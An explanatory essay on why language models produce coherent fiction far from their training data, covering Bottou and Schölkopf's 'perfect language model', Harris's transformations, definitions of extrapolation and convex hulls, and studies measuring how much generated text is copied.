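# Why language models write coherent text far from their training data, and what this shows about what they have learned

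## The argument from coherent fiction

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far, and writes by drawing one piece at a time from those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that have had further training for conversation. They write fluently not only about subjects that people have already written a great deal about, but also about situations that nobody has described. Some researchers take this as evidence that a model's training extracts some structure from its training texts that also holds outside them.

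A user might ask a chatbot for a three-thousand-word story set in a village where every spoken promise turns into a stone that the speaker must carry until the promise is kept. Ines, a beekeeper, has made three promises and carries three stones. Her brother Teo cannot speak, so he writes his promises down and carries none. The writer has to keep track of these facts. When Ines keeps her promise to mend a neighbour's ladder, one stone must disappear and two must remain. Teo should still have no stones unless the story gives a reason. The rule also implies that a merchant who promises forty deliveries a day should walk slowly, although the request never mentioned merchants. No training text can have contained these facts, because the user made up the village for the request. Chatbots still often write a passable story in which the stones behave as they should.

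### How the programs write

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the program passes over a very large collection of texts, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the program's numerical parameters so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability. Written out, the model gives a text of n tokens the probability

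p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

and training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the positions in the collection. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred costs 4.61. The formula has no term for plot, character or consistency.

To write, the program samples. It draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities afresh. Whatever the story of Ines has established by its tenth paragraph reaches the eleventh only through the text already there and what the network computes from it. (Many current chatbots write notes before they answer, but the notes are tokens too.)

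Statisticians treat the training texts as samples from a probability distribution over texts, called the training distribution. Recipes and football reports are common under this distribution, while a story about promise-stones has almost no probability.

Next-token training alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. A question may lead to an answer or to ten more questions, since both occur in the training data. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by fine-tuning, which means training it further on dialogues that people have written or approved and reinforcing the replies that human raters prefer. In *Borges and AI*, the machine-learning researchers Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf (2023) write that the basic mechanism of conversation requires only one special keyword, which works like the "send" button of a messaging program and hands the turn to the user.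 As a result, Bottou (2023) notes in the lecture slides *Intelligence artificielle*, the user's words and the model's own earlier output form one text, with no explicit distinction between them. The markers that separate the turns are also tokens in that text.

### A machine that draws on every plausible text

Bottou and Schölkopf began their essay in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT came out, because they thought science fiction gave people the wrong images of AI. They took their own images from the Argentine short-story writer Jorge Luis Borges, especially from "The Garden of Forking Paths", which describes an imaginary novel where every possible outcome of every event occurs.

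Bottou and Schölkopf imagine an infinite collection of all the texts that people have produced and all the texts that a person could read and at least superficially understand, whether or not anybody has written them. A paper tape carries the first few words of some text. An apparatus scans the tape, picks at random one place in the collection where exactly this sequence of words occurs, and prints the word that follows there on the tape. Then it does the same with the longer tape. The words on the tape always occur somewhere in the collection, so they always form the beginning of some plausible text. Bottou and Schölkopf call this apparatus a perfect language model.

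The perfect model writes coherently by definition, because the apparatus matches the whole tape and each new word narrows the set of texts that still match. Once the tape has established that Teo cannot speak, texts in which he chats over breakfast without explanation no longer match. If the apparatus matched only the last five words, Teo's inability to speak would stop affecting the text within a sentence or two.

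Real models have no such collection. Suppose that the apparatus had to work with the texts that people have written. If there are ten sensible next words at each point of a story, twenty words allow 10²⁰ sensible continuations. Bottou put the training sets of 2023 at a couple of terabytes, on the order of 10¹² bytes, so a matching passage could start in perhaps 10¹² places. At most about one continuation in a hundred million could appear in them. A collection a thousand times as large would let the apparatus match three more words. Somewhere in its first paragraph, the story of Ines would reach a sequence of words that nobody has written, and the apparatus would stop. A trained network still gives probabilities at that point, and they are often good.

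Imagining a perfect language model clarifies the problem but does not solve it. Bottou and Schölkopf grant that nobody yet fully understands how real models encode the infinite collection. Bottou claims in his slides that if a model is trained on all human writing, the support of the resulting distribution (the set of texts with probability above zero) will include whatever people could have written. This is true but rather weak, because the usual last step of these networks gives every token a probability above zero, so the support contains every string of tokens, including gibberish. A solution would have to explain why plausible unwritten texts get so much more probability than gibberish.

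The thought experiment is also mathematically imprecise, because one can't pick a text at random from an infinite collection without first deciding how probable each text is. In the abstract of the 2024 talk *The Fiction Machine*, Bottou asks, among other questions, "How can we define such a machine more rigorously?" A later abstract, on the New York Academy of Sciences' page *Leon Bottou, PhD*, presents the same questions as the outline of a research programme.

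### Narrative necessity

Narrative necessity, the requirement that a continuation fit the text so far, governs what is added to the tape. Bottou and Schölkopf distinguish it sharply from truth. Juliet may be a teenage heroine or the neighbour who loves cats, depending on the story, and the continuation has to fit whichever Juliet is on the tape. In their example from conversation, a user writes like a professor correcting a mediocre student. The plausible continuation is a mediocre student's answer, so the chatbot's answers get worse and the user feels vindicated. *The Fiction Machine* (Bottou and Schölkopf, 2025), a later version of the argument, describes programs whose stories are internally coherent but need not match the facts. The programs take facts from the training data and fill the gaps with plausible inventions.

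The separation explains why the argument uses fiction. If a chatbot correctly names the capital of Mongolia, it may have stored the sentence. No stored sentence gives the number of stones in Ines's pocket, so the answer has to come from the story. But fiction has a drawback as evidence, because readers are lenient with it. If a third stone reappears after Ines has kept her promise, it may be a mistake, but a charitable reader will take it for a twist.

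### Basic forms and transformations

Bottou and Schölkopf argue that a program can learn about unwritten texts from a finite collection because any text can be turned into others, which gives the collection structure. A writer can replace a word, change the tense or tone, rename the characters, or retell the events in another character's voice. The two take this idea from the linguist Zellig Harris, who held that all English sentences come from a small number of basic forms through a series of clearly defined transformations.

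Harris's *Linguistic Transformations for Information Retrieval* defines a construction as a sequence of word classes, such as noun–verb–noun. Each construction has a list of the word groups that actually occur in it. "Atoms emit electrons" puts the triple (atom, emit, electron) on the list for noun–verb–noun, and "Electrons are emitted by atoms" puts the same triple on the list for the passive. Two constructions with the same list are transforms of each other. Swapping the nouns is not a transformation, because a collection of texts that contains "Atoms emit electrons" is unlikely to contain "Electrons emit atoms". Kernel sentences are those that no transformation reduces further, and English has only a few patterns for them, including noun–verb, noun–verb–noun and noun–"is"–adjective. These patterns, a small stock of transformations, a dictionary and a few recursive rules for joining sentences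 together yield an unbounded number of sentences.

This is an attractive picture of what a language model learns for two reasons. First, the procedure uses only the relative positions of words, not their meanings, so a program that has only text could in principle carry it out. (As *Harris, Chomsky and the origins of transformational grammar* explains, Harris's transformations relate sentences to sentences. His student Noam Chomsky later made them operate on underlying strings that don't appear in any text.) Second, Harris did not treat absence from a sample as proof of impossibility, since nobody can say that "charged room" will never occur. His method compares whole lists, and a learner that has found two lists to be alike can use one to fill a gap in the other. If it has seen "Ines dissolved the stone", it can produce "The stone was dissolved by Ines" without having seen that sentence.

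Bottou and Schölkopf extend this from sentences to texts. They describe training as discovering basic forms and transformations together, slowly at first and then in a chain reaction. Once two phrases turn out to be similar, the sentences around them are probably similar in some subtler way, which gives new clues. A chatbot could then answer a request by finding transformations that lead from a known template to the request and applying them to the template's continuation. For Ines, the template could come from stories about debt, in which a man borrows, owes, and repays, and the debt is gone. Replacing loans with promises and debts with stones gives the continuation "she mends the ladder, and the stone is gone."

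A short passage shows how much such transformations have to do.

| Change | Passage |
|---|---|
| None | Ines promises to mend the ladder. A stone drops into her pocket, and Teo hears it land. |
| Tense | Ines promised to mend the ladder. A stone dropped into her pocket, and Teo heard it land. |
| Speaker | My sister promised to mend the ladder. A stone dropped into her pocket, and I heard it land. |
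| Setting | My sister promised to mend the antenna. A stone appeared beside her pocket, and I watched it float away. |

Changing the tense is close to one of Harris's operations. Three verbs change, while "mend" and "land" stay as they are. Changing the speaker restricts everything that comes later, even though replacing Ines with "my sister" and Teo with "I" looks just as mechanical. Teo can report a sound, but he can only guess at what Ines was thinking, and he must be writing, since he cannot speak. Moving the story to a space station changes more. Nothing drops in orbit, so the stone cannot land and Teo cannot hear it. More seriously, the village's rule no longer serves its purpose, because a weightless promise burdens nobody. The story now needs another consequence for broken promises, such as a liar's cabin slowly filling with stones, and no rule about the positions of words in a sentence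 produces that.

Harris held that transforming a sentence preserves its information in scientific and factual writing, but he expressly excluded literature and poetry. *Borges and AI* extends his idea by analogy to a wider set of transformations, and it reports no experiment showing that networks learn this way. Harris's work does support one part of the argument, that a small number of learnable regularities can produce an unlimited number of sentences no one has written. It does not establish whether those sentences would form a consistent story.

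### What grammar is for

Bottou had been puzzling over the use of such structure for some years. Bottou's slides *Artificial Intelligence Unsupervised Learning and Causation* are undated but probably come from between 2018 and 2021, since they cite an example from 2018 and give Bottou's employer as Facebook, which became Meta in 2021. They start from the observation that knowledge of grammar had done disappointingly little for the learning systems of the time. Programs that collected pairs of neighbouring words and ignored the order of the pairs sorted documents and detected sentiment as well as any others. Neural networks that took in only the sequence of words translated better than programs that used the grammatical structure of sentences.

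Bottou suspected that the benchmarks were misleading. Researchers usually report an average score over a test set, and common sentences such as "How do you do?" largely determine that average. A rare sentence, such as one about four masked men who turn up at a bank just before closing time, hardly affects it. Suppose that one test sentence in a hundred is rare. A program that gets 96 per cent of the common sentences right and every rare one wrong scores 95.04 per cent. A program that gets 95 per cent of the common sentences and 90 per cent of the rare ones right scores slightly lower, at 94.95 per cent, even though it handles rare sentences far better.

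This leads to the question in the slides of whether grammar helps to describe the distribution of existing sentences or to construct new sentences that describe new situations. If grammar is for describing new situations, an invented story is a better place to look for its benefits than an average over typical text.

Next-token training also minimises an average over existing text, so it is hard to see why it would favour structure that is useful elsewhere. Part of the answer is that nearly every long passage is unique, including the ones people have written, so a program that could only look passages up would predict even existing text badly. This gives some reason to expect training to find regularities, but it doesn't show which ones or how far they extend.

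### The argument in four steps

Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, gave the argument its most direct form in Psychology Today's *AI as a Fiction Machine* (2026), a column of 20 March that followed an interview with Bottou. In the lines that Briefly's *AI as a Fiction Machine* quotes from it, Dhar wrote that language models have no trouble expressing new ideas, including in contexts that have "nothing in common" with their training data. Dhar's explanation for why the narrative makes sense wherever it starts is that the models have picked up "general structures of language" which carry over to unfamiliar situations. (Dhar made an exception for theories that need new concepts.)

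This claim is stronger than it needs to be. Every context has something in common with the training data. The village of promise-stones shares its language with the data, as well as its bees, ladders, brothers and merchants, but these familiar parts make up a new situation. The narrative also doesn't have to make sense every time, only too often for luck to explain. With those corrections, the argument runs as follows.

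1. The text that the model writes is coherent: its characters, facts, causes and rules stay consistent.
2. The text is far from every training text.
3. Stored text cannot supply coherence there, because no stored text contains the facts that have to agree with one another.
4. So the model applies structure that it extracted from the training texts and that holds beyond them.

The first two steps can be tested by observation once researchers have decided how to measure coherence and whether to measure distance by wording or by meaning. A few impressive stories are not enough to establish them. Bottou warned in 2023 that claims about the intelligence of these models rested on anecdotes, which can mislead in either direction, and that nobody could guarantee that the test data was separate from the training data.

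The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is plainly true of whole passages that a model might copy but less plainly true of fragments. The same slides state that language models can compose memorised sentences into meaningful new ones, and list a mathematical account of how they do it among the challenges ahead. If memorised fragments and some modest skill at joining them were enough to produce the story of Ines, the conclusion would still hold, but "structure" would mean little more than that skill.

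The word can cover several things. The simplest is grammar: verbs agree with their subjects, and a story in the past tense stays in the past tense. Knowledge of how stories usually go is a richer kind, and it would lead a program to bring back in the last scene the promise that Ines made in the first. The ability to apply a rule the user has just invented to any new character, including a merchant, is richer still. A situation model would be an internal record of who is in the story and what state they are in, including that Ines has two stones in her pocket and Teo has none. Knowledge of causes goes further, and the version of the story set in orbit requires it. Bottou and Schölkopf mean this last kind when they argue that people understand a historical battle by imagining what would have followed from a different decision or better weather.

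A coherent story is evidence only for the abilities needed to make it coherent. Suppose a model writes a story in which stones are used to keep count of promises. Grammatical sentences with the wrong number of stones would be evidence that the model has learned grammar, but grammar alone wouldn't explain a correct count after forty promises, made and kept in an unfamiliar order.

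## What "far from the training data" can mean

Dhar's column, *AI as a Fiction Machine*, credits language models with reasoning "in areas that may not be represented in their training data". This could be true in four ways. The exact sentences may be new. Texts of that kind may be very rare. Texts of that kind may be impossible, so that collecting more data would never turn one up. Or nothing in the training data may have a similar meaning. A text can be far from the training data in one of these ways and close to it in another.

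### Unseen, improbable, impossible, unlike

A text is unseen if its exact sequence of words occurs nowhere in the training texts. This is a very low bar. As the counting for Bottou and Schölkopf's apparatus showed, ten acceptable next words at each step allow 10²⁰ passages of twenty words, and even a collection of 10¹³ words could hold at most one in ten million of them. Ten choices is a guess, but a lower guess only delays the result. With b choices at each step, a collection of N words runs out of room after about log N / log b words, which is 13 words for ten choices, 27 for three and 43 for two. (People don't choose evenly, of course. Proverbs and legal boilerplate recur word for word, so only measurement can show how much a model copies.)

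Nearly every long text is unseen in its exact wording, including most emails about moving a dentist's appointment. A program can also produce new wording without learning much. Suppose it stores one fairy tale and chooses between two synonyms at twenty places in it. It can write 2²⁰ versions, or about a million, and may never repeat the original, but it has learned only a list of synonyms.

Every long text has a low probability under the training distribution, so low probability alone can't show that a particular text is far from the training data. If a writer picks evenly among ten words at each step, any particular story of three thousand words has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, and so does any particular football report of that length. But some kinds of text are more probable than others. Football reports might make up one text in a thousand, and stories where promises turn into objects one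 in a billion (both numbers are guesses). A model therefore gets plenty of practice at football reports during training and very little at stories of that kind.

A text lies outside the support if its probability is exactly zero, and no finite collection can establish that. If someone draws N texts independently and finds none of a certain kind, the probability of that kind is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence, but it may not be zero. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the training support as the sequences that the model actually observed. This definition suits the paper's aim of proving when random changes to the prompt, such as added synonyms, improve a model's predictions. But it also puts practically every prompt outside the support, even a request for a sponge cake recipe in slightly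 unusual words, so "outside the support" means only "unseen".

The last standard is meaning. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the semantic novelty of a text y, given a training collection C, as

min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))].

Here φ is a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A single training document with the same content brings the novelty close to zero, even if it shares no phrase with the new text. Raw scores vary with length and subject, so Davydov and colleagues divide each similarity score by the typical score of human writing from outside the collection. A result of 1 means the model's text is about as close to the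 training texts as new human writing typically is.

Davydov and colleagues point out that this measure counts gibberish as highly novel, so for part of their study they kept only correct answers. The result also depends on φ, which may well give similar lists for "Ines kept her promise" and "Ines broke her promise", although the number of stones in her pocket depends on which is true. Cruder measures do worse. Cen and colleagues suggest the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two sequences differ, as one possible measure of semantic distance. It puts those two sentences one step apart, but puts "She did what she had said she would" far from the first, although they mean much the same.

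A sentence can also have an ordinary meaning and still be far from the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that the language model GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes. A model trained only on these stories has seen practically no typos, so the researchers could create unfamiliar input by adding one typo to each of a chosen share of the words. "Ines mneded the laddre" would be far outside such a model's training data, even though its meaning is ordinary.

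### One prompt at four scales

How far the request for a story about promise-stones is from anything in print depends on the size of the pieces of text we compare, though it looks very far.

| Scale | Example | What the training texts probably contain |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "mend the ladder" | The phrase itself, many times |
| Sentence | "Ines felt the second stone go before she had put down the hammer." | No copy, but many sentences with the same construction |
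| Scene | A sister admits to her brother that she has promised too much | Many such scenes, with money or secrets instead of stones |
| Genre | A tale where a moral failing takes physical form | Pinocchio's nose, and Marley's chain in *A Christmas Carol* |

A larger unit of text is not always farther from the training data. The phrase was old and the sentence is new, but the scene and the genre are familiar again. The village closely resembles part of *A Christmas Carol*, one of the best-known stories in English, in which Marley's ghost drags a chain that he forged by the way he lived. In *The Pilgrim's Progress*, Christian carries a burden on his back until it falls off at the cross.

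But a writer couldn't work out what happens to Ines from either book, because Marley cannot shed a link by running an errand and Christian loses his whole burden at once. The writer needs this village's rule and a record of who has promised what to get from three stones to two and to leave Teo with none. This particular combination of facts is far from the training texts, while most of the rest of the story is close to them.

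Conversely, text can consist mostly of familiar phrases and still be far from the training data. "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees, line a tin with baking paper and pour in the Senate" reads like an ordinary recipe until the last word. A comparison of short phrases would rate it as very familiar, but hardly any training text would help a model predict what should happen next.

### Inside and outside the hull

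Many researchers prefer a geometric definition, in which a prediction counts as interpolation if it is made inside the convex hull of the training data and as extrapolation if it is made outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Suppose each story gets a score from 0 to 4 for magic and another for commerce, and the training set contains a plain anecdote at (0, 0), a fairy tale at (4, 0) and a novel about a moneylender at (0, 4). The convex hull is then the triangle with these stories at its corners. A story at (1, 1) lies inside it, since it is half the anecdote plus a quarter of each of the others, while a story high in both magic and commerce, at (3, 3), lies outside.

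Even in this small example, whether a story counts as outside the training data depends on the definition. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) uses a box instead of the hull and counts an input as extrapolation only when at least one feature falls outside its training range. By that rule (3, 3) is inside, because both scores are between 0 and 4. A point can also be inside without being near any training example. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a model may predict better just outside the hull, close to a known example, than inside it where examples are sparse. A story at (4.1, 0) is outside the triangle but only 0.1 from the fairy tale, while one at (1.5, 1.5) is inside but more than 2 from every training example.

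Real data have far more than two features, which makes a new point much more likely to fall outside the hull of the earlier ones. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if N is below it. The threshold rises because each added dimension is another way in which a new point can be slightly unusual. It is about 50 points for 20 dimensions, 10¹³ for 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ for 200.

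Balestriero and colleagues then tested pictures, using a trained image network that represented each one by 512 numbers. They kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 90 per cent of the test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures with 10 numbers, 26 per cent with 20, and 1 per cent with 30. They concluded that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions. Since the networks classify pictures outside the hull very well, they also concluded that being inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise.

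The tests covered images and artificial data, not text, but *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025), an essay on chatbots and literature, applies the result to the models behind chatbots. That is probably fair, because those models represent text with thousands of numbers. But the result adds very little support to the argument from fiction, because if even an ordinary photograph of a cat requires extrapolation, a story about promise-stones is not special for requiring it too.

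*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) measured how far test pictures lie outside the convex hull of the training set. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, every test picture was outside. The farthest was about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. Random points would have been much farther away. Yousefzadeh therefore separates moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans. People usually mean only the second kind when they say "far" from the training data.

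### The reply from curved surfaces

The convex hull may also be the wrong test of whether a point lies between training examples. Suppose the training set is two ports on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Their convex hull is the straight line through the Earth that joins them, so a ship halfway across the ocean is outside the hull even though it is between the ports. High-dimensional data may similarly lie on a curved surface with few dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this and showed that such a surface does not make new points more likely to fall inside the hull if the hull is taken in the surrounding space.

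Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, measured the convex hull of the training data in a low-dimensional representation. The experiment used small image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 units. A second network compressed this layer's activity into a few numbers and reconstructed it from them. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. When each picture was represented by these numbers, almost all test pictures were inside the convex hull of the training pictures.

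With sixteen numbers per picture, about half the test pictures fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two halves. Distance to the nearest training picture predicted the classifier's accuracy much better than whether a picture was inside the hull. The classifier usually did well on pictures outside the hull but near a training example, and worse on pictures inside the hull but far from any example. The pattern held for most of the networks and distance measures, with exceptions for one weak type of network.

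The same classifier interpolates or extrapolates depending on the coordinates the researcher picks. Yousefzadeh looked for a low-dimensional surface in the 64-number layer of a trained network and found none, but did not try to flatten a curved one. Bonnasse-Gahot did, and in the resulting four or eight dimensions, a training set of tens of thousands of pictures surrounds nearly everything. The word "interpolation" is therefore not very informative until someone names the coordinates. Distance to the nearest training example is a more reliable measure, at least for these small classifiers.

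### Directions with no data

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord divides the points outside the hull into two kinds. If the weights can be negative or larger than one but still add up to one, the weighted averages of the training points fill a flat space called the affine hull. The story at (3, 3) is in this space, because it equals three quarters of the fairy tale plus three quarters of the moneylender novel minus half the anecdote. Ord reserves the word "extrapolation" for such points. If we add a third score, for how far a story runs backwards in time, and all three training stories score zero, then a story that runs backwards is off their plane, and no weighting of the three can reach it. Ord calls a prediction there *hyperpolation*.

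Ord gives cases where one can predict values in a direction in which the data never vary. Suppose that measurements along a line follow the curve cos(√(x² + 400)). Since 400 is 20², this curve is the slice at y = 20 through the surface cos(√(x² + y²)), which has the shape of circular ripples on a pond. The surface is simpler than the slice because its formula doesn't need the arbitrary-looking 400, and that is a reason to believe it also describes values off the line. Similarly, √(x² + 1) is a slice through a cone.

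A commenter on *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the paper's discussion page on the forum LessWrong, objected that these are special cases, because any set of points allows some reasonable interpolation, whereas hyperpolation seems to work only if the data happen to be a slice through something simpler. Otherwise, one can only copy the curve unchanged into the new direction.

Ord suspected that weakness at hyperpolation limits the creativity of AI systems, and cited as suggestive evidence that, as of 2024, general-purpose models seemed to have produced no new results in mathematics or science. *Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?* (2026), a blog post that adopts Ord's explanation, still put the number of wholly AI-driven discoveries at zero. That evidence no longer holds, because OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991.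 Nobody has coordinates for the space of earlier mathematics, so it is hard to say whether the proof lies outside it.

One of Ord's examples, programs that turn a single photograph into a short film, bears more directly on fiction. These programs must predict along a time axis, in which the photograph has no extent. They can do this because they were trained on films, which include thousands of first frames and what followed them. For each photograph the task is hyperpolation, but the program can learn to do it by interpolating between films. The same could be true of stories. The village of promise-stones is new to readers, but the training texts include many stories in which a writer invented a rule and worked out its consequences.

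### The dispute over Jeremy Howard's claim

This vocabulary became the subject of a public argument in March 2026, when Jeremy Howard told Tim Scarfe in an interview, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, that language models cannot extrapolate outside their training distribution. Howard built ULMFiT, an early language model with general pre-training followed by fine-tuning. He conceded that the distribution is so big, with so many ways to interpolate within it, that nobody yet knows where the limits are. A little later he weakened the claim to "it can do it, but it won't do it well".

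Howard's mathematical reason was that a curve that fits the data well will often veer off wildly where the data end, and a language model does the same in more dimensions. In research work, Howard also sees models go from very clever to "worse than stupid" several times a day. Howard discussed a compiler (a program that translates source code for a machine) that Anthropic's Claude had written in the programming language Rust, and considered it an interpolation between existing compilers and existing Rust code. As evidence, Howard cited an odd design choice that the new compiler shared with LLVM, a widely used compiler project, and apparently with nothing else.

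The curve-fitting reason proves less than it seems to. A parabola through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) falls to −80 at x = 10. The wave sin(πx/2) passes through the same three points, but it is 0 at x = 10 and always stays between −1 and 1. If the data come from this wave, a method that fits the parabola will be badly wrong at x = 10, while one that fits the wave will be exactly right. What happens beyond the data depends on the kind of curve the method tends to fit, and Howard's picture doesn't show which kind a language model resembles.

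Critics in the online discussion that followed objected instead that it is hard to name anything outside the training distribution if it includes every recombination of what people have written. After a failure, one can always say that the model must have left the distribution, but this explains nothing unless one could have predicted the failure.

They also objected that any real task is partly inside the training data and partly outside it. Suppose that a task has 100 independent features, each with a 99 per cent chance of staying within its training range. All 100 stay within range only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the box definition would count nearly two tasks in three as extrapolation, although on average 99 of the 100 features are familiar. In the story of Ines, the grammar and the family quarrel are inside the data and the rule about stones is outside it, so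 either part could cause a bad paragraph. The unfamiliar part need not be in the text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also counts changed goals, hidden assumptions and ways of interacting as shifts, and warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as interpolation. If rewriting a compiler in another language is interpolation, then so is writing a story halfway between a fairy tale and a novel about debt, and Howard could accept every coherent page about Ines without revising any claim. Howard calls this "compositional creativity" and thinks it goes surprisingly far. Whether models get worse as distance grows, and by which measure of distance, is still a factual question. To answer it, researchers have to choose the measure before they look at the results.

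### When nobody can see the collection

Even a good measure of distance is hard to apply to the best-known chatbots, because their developers do not publish the full training data and outsiders cannot look for the nearest training text. A web search is a poor substitute, since it may miss licensed books and machine-written texts. Davydov and colleagues worked with SmolLM, a family of small models, because its training texts are entirely public.

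*OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both pictures and text, relies on indirect evidence about closed models. It estimates how much its unusual test pictures overlap with the training data of open models, and infers with 95 per cent confidence that at least nine in ten open models have an overlap of no more than 5 per cent. It then uses this finding as one premise of its argument about closed models. Extending the finding to them is a reasonable guess, but a closed model could easily have different training data.

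Even without access to the training data, a user can make a request that is probably new by choosing its ingredients at random. Suppose that a story request combines six ingredients, each drawn from a list of a hundred. There are 10¹² possible combinations, so ten billion training documents with one combination each could cover at most one per cent of them. A new combination may still be close in meaning to the training documents, depending on what the lists contain.

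### The distance that the argument needs

The third step of the argument was that stored text cannot supply the coherence, because no stored text contains the facts that have to agree. Unseen wording alone does not establish this, as the synonym program shows. The argument does not require the text to lie outside the support of the training distribution, which nobody could verify for natural text. Whether text lies outside the hull of the training data depends on the coordinates, since nearly everything does in one set and hardly anything does in another.

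For this argument, a story must be far from the training data in meaning, specifically in the facts and rules that determine what can happen next. A story meets this condition if no training text, even with its names and wording changed, would settle what can happen in it. The argument is stronger if stories of that kind are also rare, because the model will then have had little training on them.

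It is hard to decide how much a story can change and still count as the same story. The debt story that could serve as a template for Ines also accounts for how many stones she has left, if the man in it took three loans and has repaid one, but it doesn't explain why Teo has none. Anyone who claims that a text is far from the training data should therefore state which substitutions they allow. A sceptic can always make the village story count as closer by allowing more substitutions, but then the model must have learned to make them consistently for three thousand words.

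## How much of the generated text is new

Suppose a chatbot had copied its story about the village of promise-stones word for word from an obscure anthology in its training data. The stones would still appear and disappear as they should, but only because the anthology's author had made the story coherent. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) point out in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* that a model that copies a paragraph produces highly coherent text only because it has learned how to copy. Coherence is evidence that a model has learned more than this only where the text is new, and how new the text looks depends on whether one compares its wording, meaning or plot with the training data.

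### Counting copied wording

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, so "mend the ladder" is a 3-gram. McCoy and colleagues built RAVEN, a set of tests, one of which looks up every n-gram of a generated text in the training data. They applied it to four types of neural network. Three, including Transformer-XL, had learned from 103 million words of Wikipedia, while OpenAI's GPT-2 had learned from 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model received 1,000 prompts from texts outside its training data and continued each for about 1,000 words. An n-gram counted as new if it occurred neither in the training data nor earlier in the same text.

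People repeat each other too, so the percentage of new text is hard to interpret without a human baseline. RAVEN uses the passage that actually followed each prompt. In text from the Wikipedia models, 2 to 3 per cent of word pairs were new, compared with 6 per cent in the human passages. For three-word sequences, the shares were 17 to 22 per cent and 31 per cent. At lengths of five words or more, most sequences were new, and above six words the models' text had a larger share of new sequences than the human text. The models mostly used familiar pairs and triples of words but combined them in new ways.

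McCoy and colleagues also compared sentence structures, meaning the tree of phrases that remains after removing the words. They found that 74 per cent of Transformer-XL's sentences had a structure found in no training sentence, compared with 76 per cent of the human sentences. For GPT-2 the figure was 64 per cent, against 61 per cent for people. This is good evidence that the models did not just slot words into stored sentence patterns. But it doesn't show that they wrote anything unusual, since ordinary Wikipedia articles are also full of new sentence structures.

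The same models sometimes copied long passages from their training data. GPT-2 several times reproduced a passage of more than 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repetition in the training data causes this. The Wikipedia training set has 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and they share many sentences. All three models trained on it generated the same 100-word passage, which occurs 56 times in the training set.

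### Larger models and a better baseline

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, checked texts generated by Pythia, a family of eight open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They compared the texts with the Pile, a public collection of 334 billion tokens, about thirty times as large as GPT-2's training data. Searching the Pile naively for every n-gram would take far too long, so their program Rusty-DAWG builds an index in which lookup time does not depend on the size of the collection.

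The largest Pythia model showed the opposite of RAVEN's results for both short and long sequences. Its short sequences were new slightly more often than those in human text, with 8 per cent of its token pairs new, against 5 per cent for people. Its sequences longer than four tokens were new less often. At 10 tokens, 93 per cent were new, against 98 per cent for people, and at 100 tokens, 99 per cent were new, against 100 per cent. About 7 per cent of the model's 10-token sequences therefore occur in its training data, roughly three times the human rate. (One figure caption in the paper gives the wrong direction for long sequences, but the abstract and discussion agree with these numbers.)

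Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of human text. Merrill and colleagues first used documents held back from the Pile, much as RAVEN had done with its collections. A quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, which suggests that the Pile contains many duplicates. Almost any model looks original compared with such text, so they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. Duplicates could also have made RAVEN's models look more original, although Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference in results comes from the larger models and data.

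Larger models also copied more. One measure of copying is the length, at each token, of the longest run of text ending there that also occurs in the training data. This length averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model, 6.2 for the largest and 4.7 for the human text. The sampling method affected copying even more. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, which makes probable tokens even more likely to be drawn, reduced the share of new 10-token sequences from 93 to 71 per cent. Much of what the largest model copied was of little interest, such as a software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

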